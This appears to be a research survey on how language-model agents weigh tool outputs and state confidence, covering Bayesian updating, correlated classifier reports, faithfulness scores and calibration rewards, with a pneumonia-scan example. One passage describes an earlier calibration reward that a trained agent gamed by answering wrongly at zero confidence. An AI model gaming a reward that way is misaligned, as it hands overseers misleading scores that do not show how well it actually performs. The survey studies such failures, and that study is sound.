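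Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy on similar questions. As the adviser's stated accuracy rose, Gemma changed its answer more often, as it should. But when it couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far on average as Bayes' rule would, compared with 1.095 times for supporting advice.

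Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a scan is clear, and a tool with a stated accuracy of 70% reports pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. If it fell 2.58 times as far, it would reach 37%, and the agent would write "pneumonia" when it should have written that the scan is probably clear.

With two options, a Bayesian reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily.

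| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

A tool with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence on a model's answer. But a tool result that contradicts the model's answer can sway it too much, even when the prompt states the tool's accuracy and explains what that means.

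When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed that answer after opposing advice in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also made it more confident without any new evidence. Even after adjusting for this boost, opposing advice moved its confidence twice as far as it should have. An agent that drafts its conclusion before running the classifier may therefore stick to the draft, so collecting the tool scores first seems better.

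GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, while a small DeepSeek model failed to follow advice at all. These models are now old, and none of them had to write a conclusion. Still, the contrast with the search labels suggests an easy improvement. The tool could return a sentence explaining its score instead of a bare "0.70".

### Evidence that someone else reported

Attributing a result to a source could also change how much weight the next model gives it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a situation and a conclusion, and asked how likely the conclusion was with and without an extra sentence. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The extra sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

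In 13 of the 15 main configurations of models and settings, the reported version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less than the stated version did. For gpt-6.1-sol, the stated version moved it by an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction, and the reported version moved it 5.4 points less, or about four fifths as far.

Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but these models didn't simply scale down their response. With gpt-6.1-sol, the share of answers that moved in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7% when the evidence was reported. With the smaller OLMo-2, reporting cut the effect of supporting evidence from 14.4 points to 4.7 but left the effect of opposing evidence unchanged. Jhang had no benchmark for how much each answer should have changed, so the results can't show whether a model discounted too much or too little.

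This slightly favours naming the source precisely in the pneumonia note. "The image classifier gives a 72% probability" provides the next model with more information than "someone said", and the classifier's record can justify discounting the figure by a specific amount. Jhang tested only the anonymous wording, however, so we don't know how models would treat a named classifier.

### How much an agent should defer

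How far an agent should defer to a tool depends on the agent's own accuracy as well as the tool's. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time. An agent that is right 60% of the time on its own gains 20 percentage points by always deferring to it, while one that is right 90% of the time loses 10. Kawada and Kellis confirmed this pattern in experiments on 12 models, in which the same evidence improved weaker models' answers and worsened stronger models' answers. A developer who upgrades the agent's model may therefore need to change how much it defers, even if the tool stays the same.

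How strongly a report supports a diagnosis also depends on which errors the tool makes, and a label of "80% reliable" doesn't specify them. Suppose the 80% tool reports pneumonia, and the agent is deciding between pneumonia and atelectasis. If the tool spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong conditions, it would report pneumonia for only 2% of atelectasis patients, so the report favours pneumonia by 0.80/0.02, or 40 to 1. If the tool's errors on atelectasis patients are always reports of pneumonia, the ratio is 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1.

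Tool errors are especially harmful when the agent tends to make the same ones. Kawada and Kellis found that models accepted a wrong answer more readily if they already considered it likely. They give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. A calculator that returns 137 has the right last digit, so a quick check of that digit won't expose the error, and a model already inclined to answer 137 will take the result as confirmation.

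Models also gave their own prior belief too little weight. In arithmetic tests, after seeing a proposed answer, they gave their initial log-odds a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65, whereas a Bayesian reasoner would use a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.4, an agent that initially favours its own answer by 9 to 1 acts as if the odds were only 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1. This would help explain why models so often replace answers they already know with false results.

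Models also commonly make the opposite mistake in mathematics, ignoring a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to write and run code while solving problems. In one example, the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model followed its own reasoning and answered 18. Such mistakes accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and dataset examined.

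Their remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, uses the model's confidence in the code it wrote.

1. When the model calls the code executor, the software pauses it and extracts the code.
2. It takes the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the code and calculates the geometric mean, which a few doubtful tokens can pull down sharply.
3. If this confidence reaches a threshold chosen by experiment, the software adds a message telling the model to accept the result and answer. Otherwise, the message tells it to use the result to reconsider its reasoning and code.

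Across five sets of mathematics problems, this raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain took ReTool-32B from 61.7% to 69.2%. The method needs access to token probabilities, and it works because the main risk is that the model has written the wrong program. High confidence in a call to an X-ray classifier would show only that the agent was sure which scan to send, and wouldn't make the 0.72 more reliable.

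The two kinds of failure are compatible, because each study could detect only one of them. Yang and colleagues could detect only too much trust, because they measured adoption of false results, while Xu and colleagues could detect only too little, because they counted correct results that the model had ignored when it answered wrongly. A better test of a reliability label would mix true and false results at the stated rate, so that a source labelled 0.80 was right four times out of five. Researchers could then check whether the agent relied on the source to the right extent and whether its written answers sounded about 80% sure.

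## Experiments on combining several uncertain reports

Suppose an agent runs three classifiers on the same scan and all of them report pneumonia. If they make their mistakes independently, this is strong evidence, because they will rarely all be wrong about the same patient. But if they learned from the same mislabelled scans, they may well be wrong together, and the second and third reports add little to the first. An agent that still treats them as three separate findings is double counting, and its note will be overconfident.

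### How much three agreeing reports are worth

For numerical estimates, such as three forecasts of next week's admissions, there is a standard formula, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. Suppose *k* estimates have normally distributed errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. Together they are as precise as this many independent estimates:

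*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Three forecasts are equivalent to 3 independent ones if their correlation ρ is 0, about 1.9 if ρ is 0.3, and 1 if ρ is 1. Each additional tool helps less than the one before. At a correlation of 0.3, even a hundred forecasts are equivalent to no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

Yes-or-no reports need a slightly different calculation. In Shao and colleagues' model, a source has its own reading of the truth, and each of its three reports repeats that reading with occasional random errors. Each report is correct 65% of the time. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source, so it is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when the reports are copies. In the pneumonia case, the source could be a set of training scans shared by the classifiers, each of which gives one report.

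Suppose all three reports say "pneumonia" and the odds were even beforehand. One report alone gives odds of 0.65/0.35, or 1.857, whose natural logarithm is 0.619. We multiply 0.619 by the number of independent reports the three are equivalent to, then convert the result back to a probability.

| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Log-odds | Odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
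| 0 (independent) | 3.000 | 1.857 | 6.41 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.054 | 2.87 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.789 | 2.20 | 0.688 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.000 | 0.619 | 1.86 | 0.650 |

The 1.702 comes from Bayes' rule. At a dependence of 0.3, the source's reading is right 74.9% of the time, and each report differs from that reading 19.9% of the time. All three reports would then read "pneumonia" for 38.7% of patients who have it and 13.5% of those who don't, and the ratio of these two rates is the odds of 2.87. The formula for forecasts would have given 1.875 and a probability of 0.76, so it is a fair approximation here.

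Two reports of "pneumonia" and one of "clear" together provide exactly as much evidence as a single report of "pneumonia", at any dependence between the reports below 1. The dependence changes the combined evidence only when the reports agree.

The prior still matters. In the clinic where one scan in ten shows pneumonia, three agreeing reports justify a probability of 42% if they are independent and 17% if they are copies, so writing "Three tools confirm pneumonia" would be wrong in both cases.

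### Telling models to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 invented cases ("worlds"), 744 at each of the four dependence levels. In each world, two sources each gave three reports about a hidden state that was either 0 or 1. The prompt stated the prior, the accuracy of the reports, the dependence and which reports shared a source, so each world had an exact posterior, the probability given by applying Bayes' rule to everything in the prompt.

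Four models answered every world from a plain list of the reports, and again with the added rule "for each source, use only its earliest original report and count it once". The researchers measured the squared distance between each answer and the exact posterior.

Counting one report per source is correct only when the reports from each source are copies. If all six reports agree and their errors are independent, the exact posterior, starting from even odds, is 0.976, but this rule gives 0.775. Shao and colleagues could calculate the average error of any such rule without running a model.

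| Rule | Independent | 0.3 | 0.6 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority verdict | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

A count-once rule is better if it takes the majority verdict rather than the earliest report, which may be the odd one out. The experiment tested the earliest-report version, so its results don't rule out better versions of the instruction.

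Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol didn't need a rule to come within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. The next table shows how much weight each model gave three agreeing reports, measured in independent reports.

| Model, without the rule | Independent | 0.3 | 0.6 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
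| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |

Haiku treated three copies almost like three independent reports. Luna made the opposite mistake and repeated the prior in more than half of its answers. The figures for these two models are rough because they come from a simple formula that fits their answers poorly.

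Without the rule, Opus and Sol weighted the evidence correctly, and their mean squared error was almost zero. With the rule added, they followed it in all 744 independent worlds and so discarded most of the evidence. Their mean squared error rose to 0.044, a typical error of 21 percentage points.

Haiku followed the rule almost as closely, in 727 of the 744 independent worlds and 729 of the 744 worlds with copies. Its error rose from 0.0139 to 0.0434 in the independent worlds but fell from 0.0312 to 0.0010 in the worlds with copies. Luna gave the rule's answer in only 165 of the independent worlds, and in 164 of those the rule's answer equalled the prior. Yet its error fell from 0.0789 to 0.0648, because the instruction moved some of its answers away from the prior and towards the exact posterior.

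A model can follow the instruction and still be wrong. A developer who checked only whether models followed the instruction would rank Opus and Sol first in the independent worlds, where the instruction harmed them most. It is more useful to compare each model's error with and without the instruction.

A gentler note against both over-counting and under-counting never raised a model's average error by more than 0.0002. But it lowered Haiku's error on copies by only 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the count-once rule. Listing the reports under source headings made little difference on average.

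Shao and colleagues preregistered two tests, both of averages over the four models, so these comparisons between models are descriptive. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off. This difference may explain much of the gap.

### Copied and grouped evidence

Other experiments test whether models notice when reports share an origin in more ordinary text. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and added one of three kinds of support for one claim: a repeat of the same report, a second speaker passing on the same observation, or a second speaker with a separate observation. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of support moved the models' choices.

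| Model | Repeat | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

The first two columns should be close to zero, since neither change adds an observation. GPT-5.4's values are close to zero, but plain repetition shifted Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and it shifted GPT-6 Sol's in the opposite direction. The experiment had no exact posterior for comparison, so it can't show whether a 75-point shift is too large for a separate observation.

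Zhang and colleagues also found that models can identify a relevant fact without using it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol always identified which of two sources had the better track record, but when the researchers swapped the track records, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 100 points and GPT-5.4's by only 6. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine, where several papers may describe the same clinical trial. Models could identify papers that shared a trial and still give the extra papers too much weight.

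Telling a model where documents came from can also make it too cautious. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used exact copies, model-written summaries and independent reports. As Shao and colleagues describe the results, such statements could reduce the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 log-odds, or 1 to 3 percentage points when starting from even odds.

The layout of evidence affects how much weight models give it, even when the words stay the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented four passages from one document to four small models, either as one record or as four. Splitting the passages into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

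Much of that effect came from the extra headings and labels. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of slots, headings and tokens, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points but kept the same direction. In a further test with invented products, the effect reversed for some models, and the order of the records mattered a great deal. A developer therefore can't assume that splitting a tool return into more records will always add the same weight.

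Summarising evidence as a count can also change how much weight a model gives it. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), prompts gave two Qwen models sixteen new observations either as a count or listed one by one. The count moved the models' estimates about twice as far as the list did. An agent could therefore react differently to a tool's record depending on whether the tool returns a total or a list of past cases.

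### When nobody states the dependence

The prompts used by Shao and colleagues contained every figure needed for the exact posterior. This tests the arithmetic well, but an agent with three classifiers will rarely have those figures. In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers replaced the exact dependence with one of four verbal levels and withheld two related figures. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 worlds, and Sol in 435. Both had done so in all 998 when the prompt included the figures. The models had no way to calculate the full-information answer without the missing figures, but the drop shows how much their near-perfect results depended on being given them.

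A developer can estimate the dependence by running the tools on the same labelled scans. If two tools are each right on 65 of 100 scans and their errors are independent, both should be right on about 42. If both are right on 49, the dependence is about 0.3. With only 100 scans, though, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so three agreeing reports would justify a probability between about 70% and 81%. If the tools have no shared record, the agent could give both extremes, 65% if the tools always make the same mistakes and 87% if their errors are independent.

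Software can't reliably tell from the text alone whether reports share an origin. Two identical notes might come from two doctors who examined the patient separately, or one might be a copy of the other. Copies can also be reworded, and a text-similarity detector in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) never recognised a news article that a language model had rewritten. A label in the text isn't enough either, because Kawada and Kellis found that a claimed source changed how much weight evidence received even when nothing in the transcript authenticated it. The software that runs the tools should therefore record which tool, model and input produced each report, and keep that record where the reports can't alter it.

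### Doing the arithmetic in code

Once that record exists, ordinary code can combine the scores. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes having the language model interpret the evidence and having code add up the log-odds. The code starts from the prior and adds one term for each source. The term is negative if the source could have reported pneumonia but didn't. The sum is exact only if the sources are independent given the diagnosis and the developer knows how often each one reports pneumonia in patients who have it and in patients who don't.

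When *m* sources share an origin, the code can multiply their combined evidence by 1/[1 + ρ(*m* − 1)], a discount described in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026). This is the same formula as for correlated forecasts, so it is only approximate for yes/no findings.

Suppose three classifiers, calibrated on scans of which half showed pneumonia, each return 0.72. Each score contributes ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.944, to the log-odds, for a total of 2.833. With ρ at 0.3, the discount reduces this to 1.771. In the clinic where one scan in ten shows pneumonia, the prior log-odds are −2.197, so the combined log-odds are −0.426 and the probability of pneumonia is about 40%. It would be 65% if the classifiers were independent and 22%, the same as for a single classifier, if they were copies.

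Opus and Sol show that a model can do comparable arithmetic itself, but not every model can, and the prompt matters. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction not to show any reasoning, the number of worlds in which Haiku came within 0.001 of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75 of 998. The two runs also took place at different times, but a calculation in code wouldn't depend on either factor. (Developers could instead train a model on exact Bayesian answers, as in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026).)

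Combining reports in code also has limits. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tested pooling on agents that each held part of the evidence. When their readings of a machine were independent given its state and the evidence they shared, pooling their probabilities recovered the exact posterior for all 32 possible patterns. But when the task was to judge compatibility, pooling got only 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that read the underlying specifications got all 60. For example, if one agent knows only the size of a plug and another knows only the size of a socket, neither can estimate a useful probability that the two fit.

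The code also needs the right inputs. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), moving the counting of past events into code gave gains that varied by task and were sometimes modest. The main remaining difficulty was specifying which events to count. When three classifiers read one scan, it is easy to specify which reports to combine, and the agent could write: "Three classifiers each give 72%. Allowing for their overlapping errors (assumed correlation 0.3) and for how rare pneumonia is here, the probability is about 40%."

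## Measurements of the confidence models state, with and without tools

The 40% in that note comes from three tool scores and a calculation in code. An agent may also state how sure it is of its own conclusion, for example by writing "I am 90% confident in this reading". Researchers call such statements verbalised confidence, and test them against estimates of the model's internal uncertainty or against how often its answers are right. Most of this work does not involve tool scores, so it bears on the probability an agent gives for its own conclusion, and only indirectly on how the agent reports a classifier's probability.

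### Estimating a model's own uncertainty

Developers with access to a model's internals can start from the probability it gave each token in its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.43. The product falls as answers get longer, so many methods use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.76 here. Both figures depend on wording as well as meaning. As Lin and colleagues point out, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups.

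Developers without that access can ask the agent the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If it answers "pneumonia" in 14 of 20 samples and "clear" in 6, its confidence in pneumonia is 0.7.

The method of measuring a model's confidence that takes the least compute is to ask the model directly. The developer can request a percentage, or ask whether the answer is true or false and use the probability the model assigns to "True".

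None of these methods measures a tool's error. Suppose the miscalibrated tool B returns 0.72 for a group in which only 40% of patients have pneumonia. The agent copies "72%" with a token probability close to 1 and writes the same figure in all 20 samples. If the developer asks whether it is sure, it will probably say yes. All three methods would indicate high confidence because the mistake happened before the model read the number. Rerunning the classifier for each sample doesn't help if it always gives the same score for the same scan. Asking the agent directly could help if the prompt included tool B's record, but then the useful information would come from the record.

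Lin and colleagues argue that tool noise comes from outside the model, so examining the model can't reveal it. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compare all three methods on agents that use tools and state that they don't measure the uncertainty of what the tools return.

### The faithfulness formula

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to score whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. For an answer that makes *N* claims, the score is:

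faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |decisiveness of the claim − confidence in the claim|

Decisiveness is a second language model's estimate of the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that don't contradict the claim.

Their example is an answer that states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, but hedges his birth year, 1961, with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Suppose the judge rates the decisiveness of the two claims at 1.0 and 0.5, and that all 20 samples are consistent with the first claim and 18 with the second. The confidences are then 1.0 and 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without the hedge, the second gap would be 0.1 and faithfulness would rise to 0.95. The formula therefore penalises too much hedging as well as too little.

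The faithfulness score can also penalise an agent for reporting a tool's uncertainty. Suppose the classifier returns 0.72 for pneumonia, and the agent writes "Pneumonia is likely" or something similar in every sample. Hedged answers still count as agreement, so the agent's confidence in pneumonia is 1. If the judge rates "likely" at 0.72, the note's faithfulness is 0.72, while "The scan shows pneumonia" would score 1. To test how well the note conveys the classifier's uncertainty, a developer should replace the model's confidence in the formula with the tool score. The hedged note then scores 1 and the plain one 0.72.

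Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three early Gemini models on factual questions. They averaged faithfulness within each of ten confidence levels and then across the levels, because otherwise a model that is nearly always confident could score well without hedging. A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on this measure. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best result with an instruction to express uncertainty was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra.

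Those models are long out of date, but the score is still in use, and 0.5 is too low a baseline for it. If a model's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it could word every answer at a decisiveness of 0.5 and score 0.75 without tracking its confidence at all, because the average gap between decisiveness and confidence would be 0.25. Yona and colleagues directly checked whether decisiveness rises with confidence, and found only a weak correlation even in two of the best cases.

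### MetaFaith's benchmark and prompts

*MetaFaith* applied the same score to 16 models on 10 datasets, including maths, science and common-sense questions. Without instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. Asking for uncertainty helped, but the exact wording of the request mattered little. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones.

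The benchmark also tested methods designed to match a model's confidence to its accuracy. Two of them cut faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. I'm cautious about the size of that drop, because even a model that hedged in exactly the wrong places should score about 0.25 if its answers cover every level of confidence, so a score of 0.10 suggests gaps in the data. Still, a model's wording can match its own confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to the truth.

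The prompting method in the same paper works as follows.

1. A developer gives a template to a strong model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes an instruction from it.
2. The instruction describes the answering model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a good sense of when its own answers are right. The most effective version also gives examples of hedged wording.
3. The developer adds the instruction to the answering model's system prompt. No training or access to internals is necessary.

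This improved faithfulness by up to 61% and had little effect on accuracy. In 83% of comparisons, human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a basic prompt to express uncertainty. A further test on one set of factual questions examined the examples and the description of the model separately.

| Model | Basic prompt | Examples of hedging only | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
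| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of each model's gain came from the examples alone. No score exceeds 0.75, which a model would earn by using the same moderate hedge everywhere, so the scores can't show whether the method puts hedges in the right places or mostly adds more of them. The annotators' preference is better evidence that the answers improved, though they might just like a more cautious tone.

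For the pneumonia note, I expect a prompt like this to help only with the agent's own judgment. It directs the model to reflect on its own knowledge, but the classifier's 0.72 is already in the tool output.

### When stated and internal confidence diverge

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence stated as a number, rather than as a hedge, matches a model's internal confidence. The study used 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The study compared this rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

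The correlation between the two measures was 0.48 when each was averaged for every combination of model, task and prompt. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. The lower figure matters more to a doctor deciding whether to trust a single note.

Part of the problem is that many models use very few of the available numbers. Smaller models without instruction training often answered 8 or 10 whatever the question, while larger instruction-trained models often had internal probabilities close to 1. Either pattern leaves little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, in which many different internal states produce the same number.

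A wider range of confidence values can improve the ranking of answers without making the values accurate, as with tool B's scores. The usual measure of their accuracy is calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence and weighted by group size. If a model states 80% for answers that are right 40% of the time, and 90% for an equal number that are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.35.

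Instruction-trained models had a calibration error of 0.287 in the study, compared with 0.191 for models without that training. Their stated confidence correlated slightly more with the internal measure, but this difference wasn't significant.

Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text in the prompt also raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its link to the internal probabilities. Telling the model to reflect its internal probabilities did not significantly help. An agent's stated confidence of 90% could therefore depend partly on whether the user has just praised the agent.

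A model's confidence ratings can still be useful. In a small test, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. A majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence out of 10 raised this to 78.3%. After testing such ratings on past cases, a developer could use them to decide which notes a doctor should check first.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the internal probabilities are not a gold standard either. A low correlation shows that the two measures disagree, but not which one is wrong.

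### Search, code and confidence in wrong answers

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, examined how a model's stated confidence changes when it gets a tool. They tested Qwen2.5 3B without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful tool use. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code executor for maths problems.

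The table shows the average confidence the model stated in its wrong answers. It covers only questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups, so the changes in confidence can't be due to easier questions dropping out.

| Questions | Tool | Without tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
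| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. The differences between the model without a tool and the trained agent were statistically significant. But even the code agent averaged at least 87% confidence in its wrong answers.

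Xuan and colleagues suggest that the feedback from the tools explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The agent may then trust its answer more because it has searched. Xuan and colleagues place most other tools between these two. An X-ray classifier is deterministic, like code, but it gives a score for almost any image and no warning when the score is wrong. If their explanation is right, the classifier's effect on confidence may be closer to that of search.

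The experiment used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. It also doesn't show that search makes calibration worse overall, because the trained agent was more confident in its wrong answers but gave fewer of them. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% for the trained agent. If the model without search was about 88% confident in all its answers, its confidence was roughly 72 points too high, compared with 53 points for the trained agent.

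### A reward for accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained agents to state better confidence levels. The agent gives a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and receives this reward:

- if the answer is right: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- if the answer is wrong: −β₂ × *q*²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the stated confidence affects the reward. With both equal to 1, the reward is 1.99 for a right answer at 90% confidence, −0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%, and −0.01 for a wrong answer at 10%. If the agent states confidence *q* and its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is *p*(2 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*², which is highest when the agent states its true chance, *q* = *p*.

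The constant 1 for a right answer matters because, under an earlier version of the reward that also favoured accurate confidence, a right answer at zero confidence received no more than a wrong answer at the same confidence. An agent could therefore avoid any penalty by answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. Under that reward, Qwen2.5 3B had a calibration error of only 0.091 on Natural Questions, but its accuracy was 22.3%, about half that of the standard search agent.

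The new reward avoided this problem. The table compares Qwen2.5 3B after standard tool training and after training with the new reward.

| Test | Tool | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia search | 43.1% → 45.5% | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.600 → 0.699 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | Wikipedia search | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
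| SimpleQA Verified | Live web search | 76.2% → 76.2% | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.659 → 0.823 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 77.0% → 76.9% | 0.151 → 0.057 | 0.622 → 0.636 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 18.2% → 20.8% | 0.692 → 0.573 | 0.489 → 0.548 |

The improvement carried over to questions and a search engine not used in training. With live web search, two slightly larger models also became better calibrated, but their AUROC fell, so their confidence was less useful for picking out wrong answers. On AIME 2024, the calibration error was still 0.573 after training with the reward.

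In the two SimpleQA rows, the standard agent's confidence also depended little on the quality of its tool. Its accuracy was 35% with Wikipedia search and 76% with live web search. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia search and 97% with live web search. This closely parallels the pneumonia case, where an agent should be much less sure after reading tool B's score than after reading tool A's.

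All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the reward covers one overall confidence in a short answer. It contains nothing about whether the agent reports a tool's number correctly. (Training on the wording of hedges is a separate line of work.)

### An audit of six larger agents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested much stronger models in September 2026. The agents answered 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, three times each, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and mixed them with many irrelevant ones in the other.

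When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and about 95% of those were right. The next table shows the answers given with at least 90% confidence when the evidence was buried among other material.

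| Model | Answers at 90% or more | Average stated confidence | Graded as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76 | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97.4% | 78.2% |

The models whose stated confidence better matched their accuracy also stated lower confidence more often, which gives a reader some idea of which answers to check. But these lower confidence levels matched accuracy less closely. Fable 5 stated confidence between 80% and 89% in 26 answers and was right in 65% of them.

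The size of these gaps is uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million", and Sánchez ruled two of the 41 questions defective. Across all six models, 120 of the 167 wrong answers to buried questions (72%) had a stated confidence of 80% or more. Under a provisional regrading, that share fell to about half, so roughly 70 or more of the 120 must no longer have counted as errors. The real gap for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be much smaller than 17 points. Sánchez found that many confident errors remained under every grading method, which is a safer conclusion than any exact figure.

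### Estimating whether a whole run succeeded

Bouchard and Chauhan measured how well stated confidence and other methods of judging a finished run ranked successful runs above failed ones. They used five models and 478 tasks, in which agents called tools and, on most tasks, dealt with a simulated customer.

Each task was run three more times to measure agreement. One version of the measure compares the sets of actions the agent took in different runs. If one run searches the image archive and calls the classifier, and another does both and also looks up the patient's history, the runs share two of three actions, so the agreement is 0.67. Another version asks a separate model whether two runs reached the same outcome.

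| Method | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Asking the model to assess its run | one model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement in actions | three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement in final messages | three runs and a comparison model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
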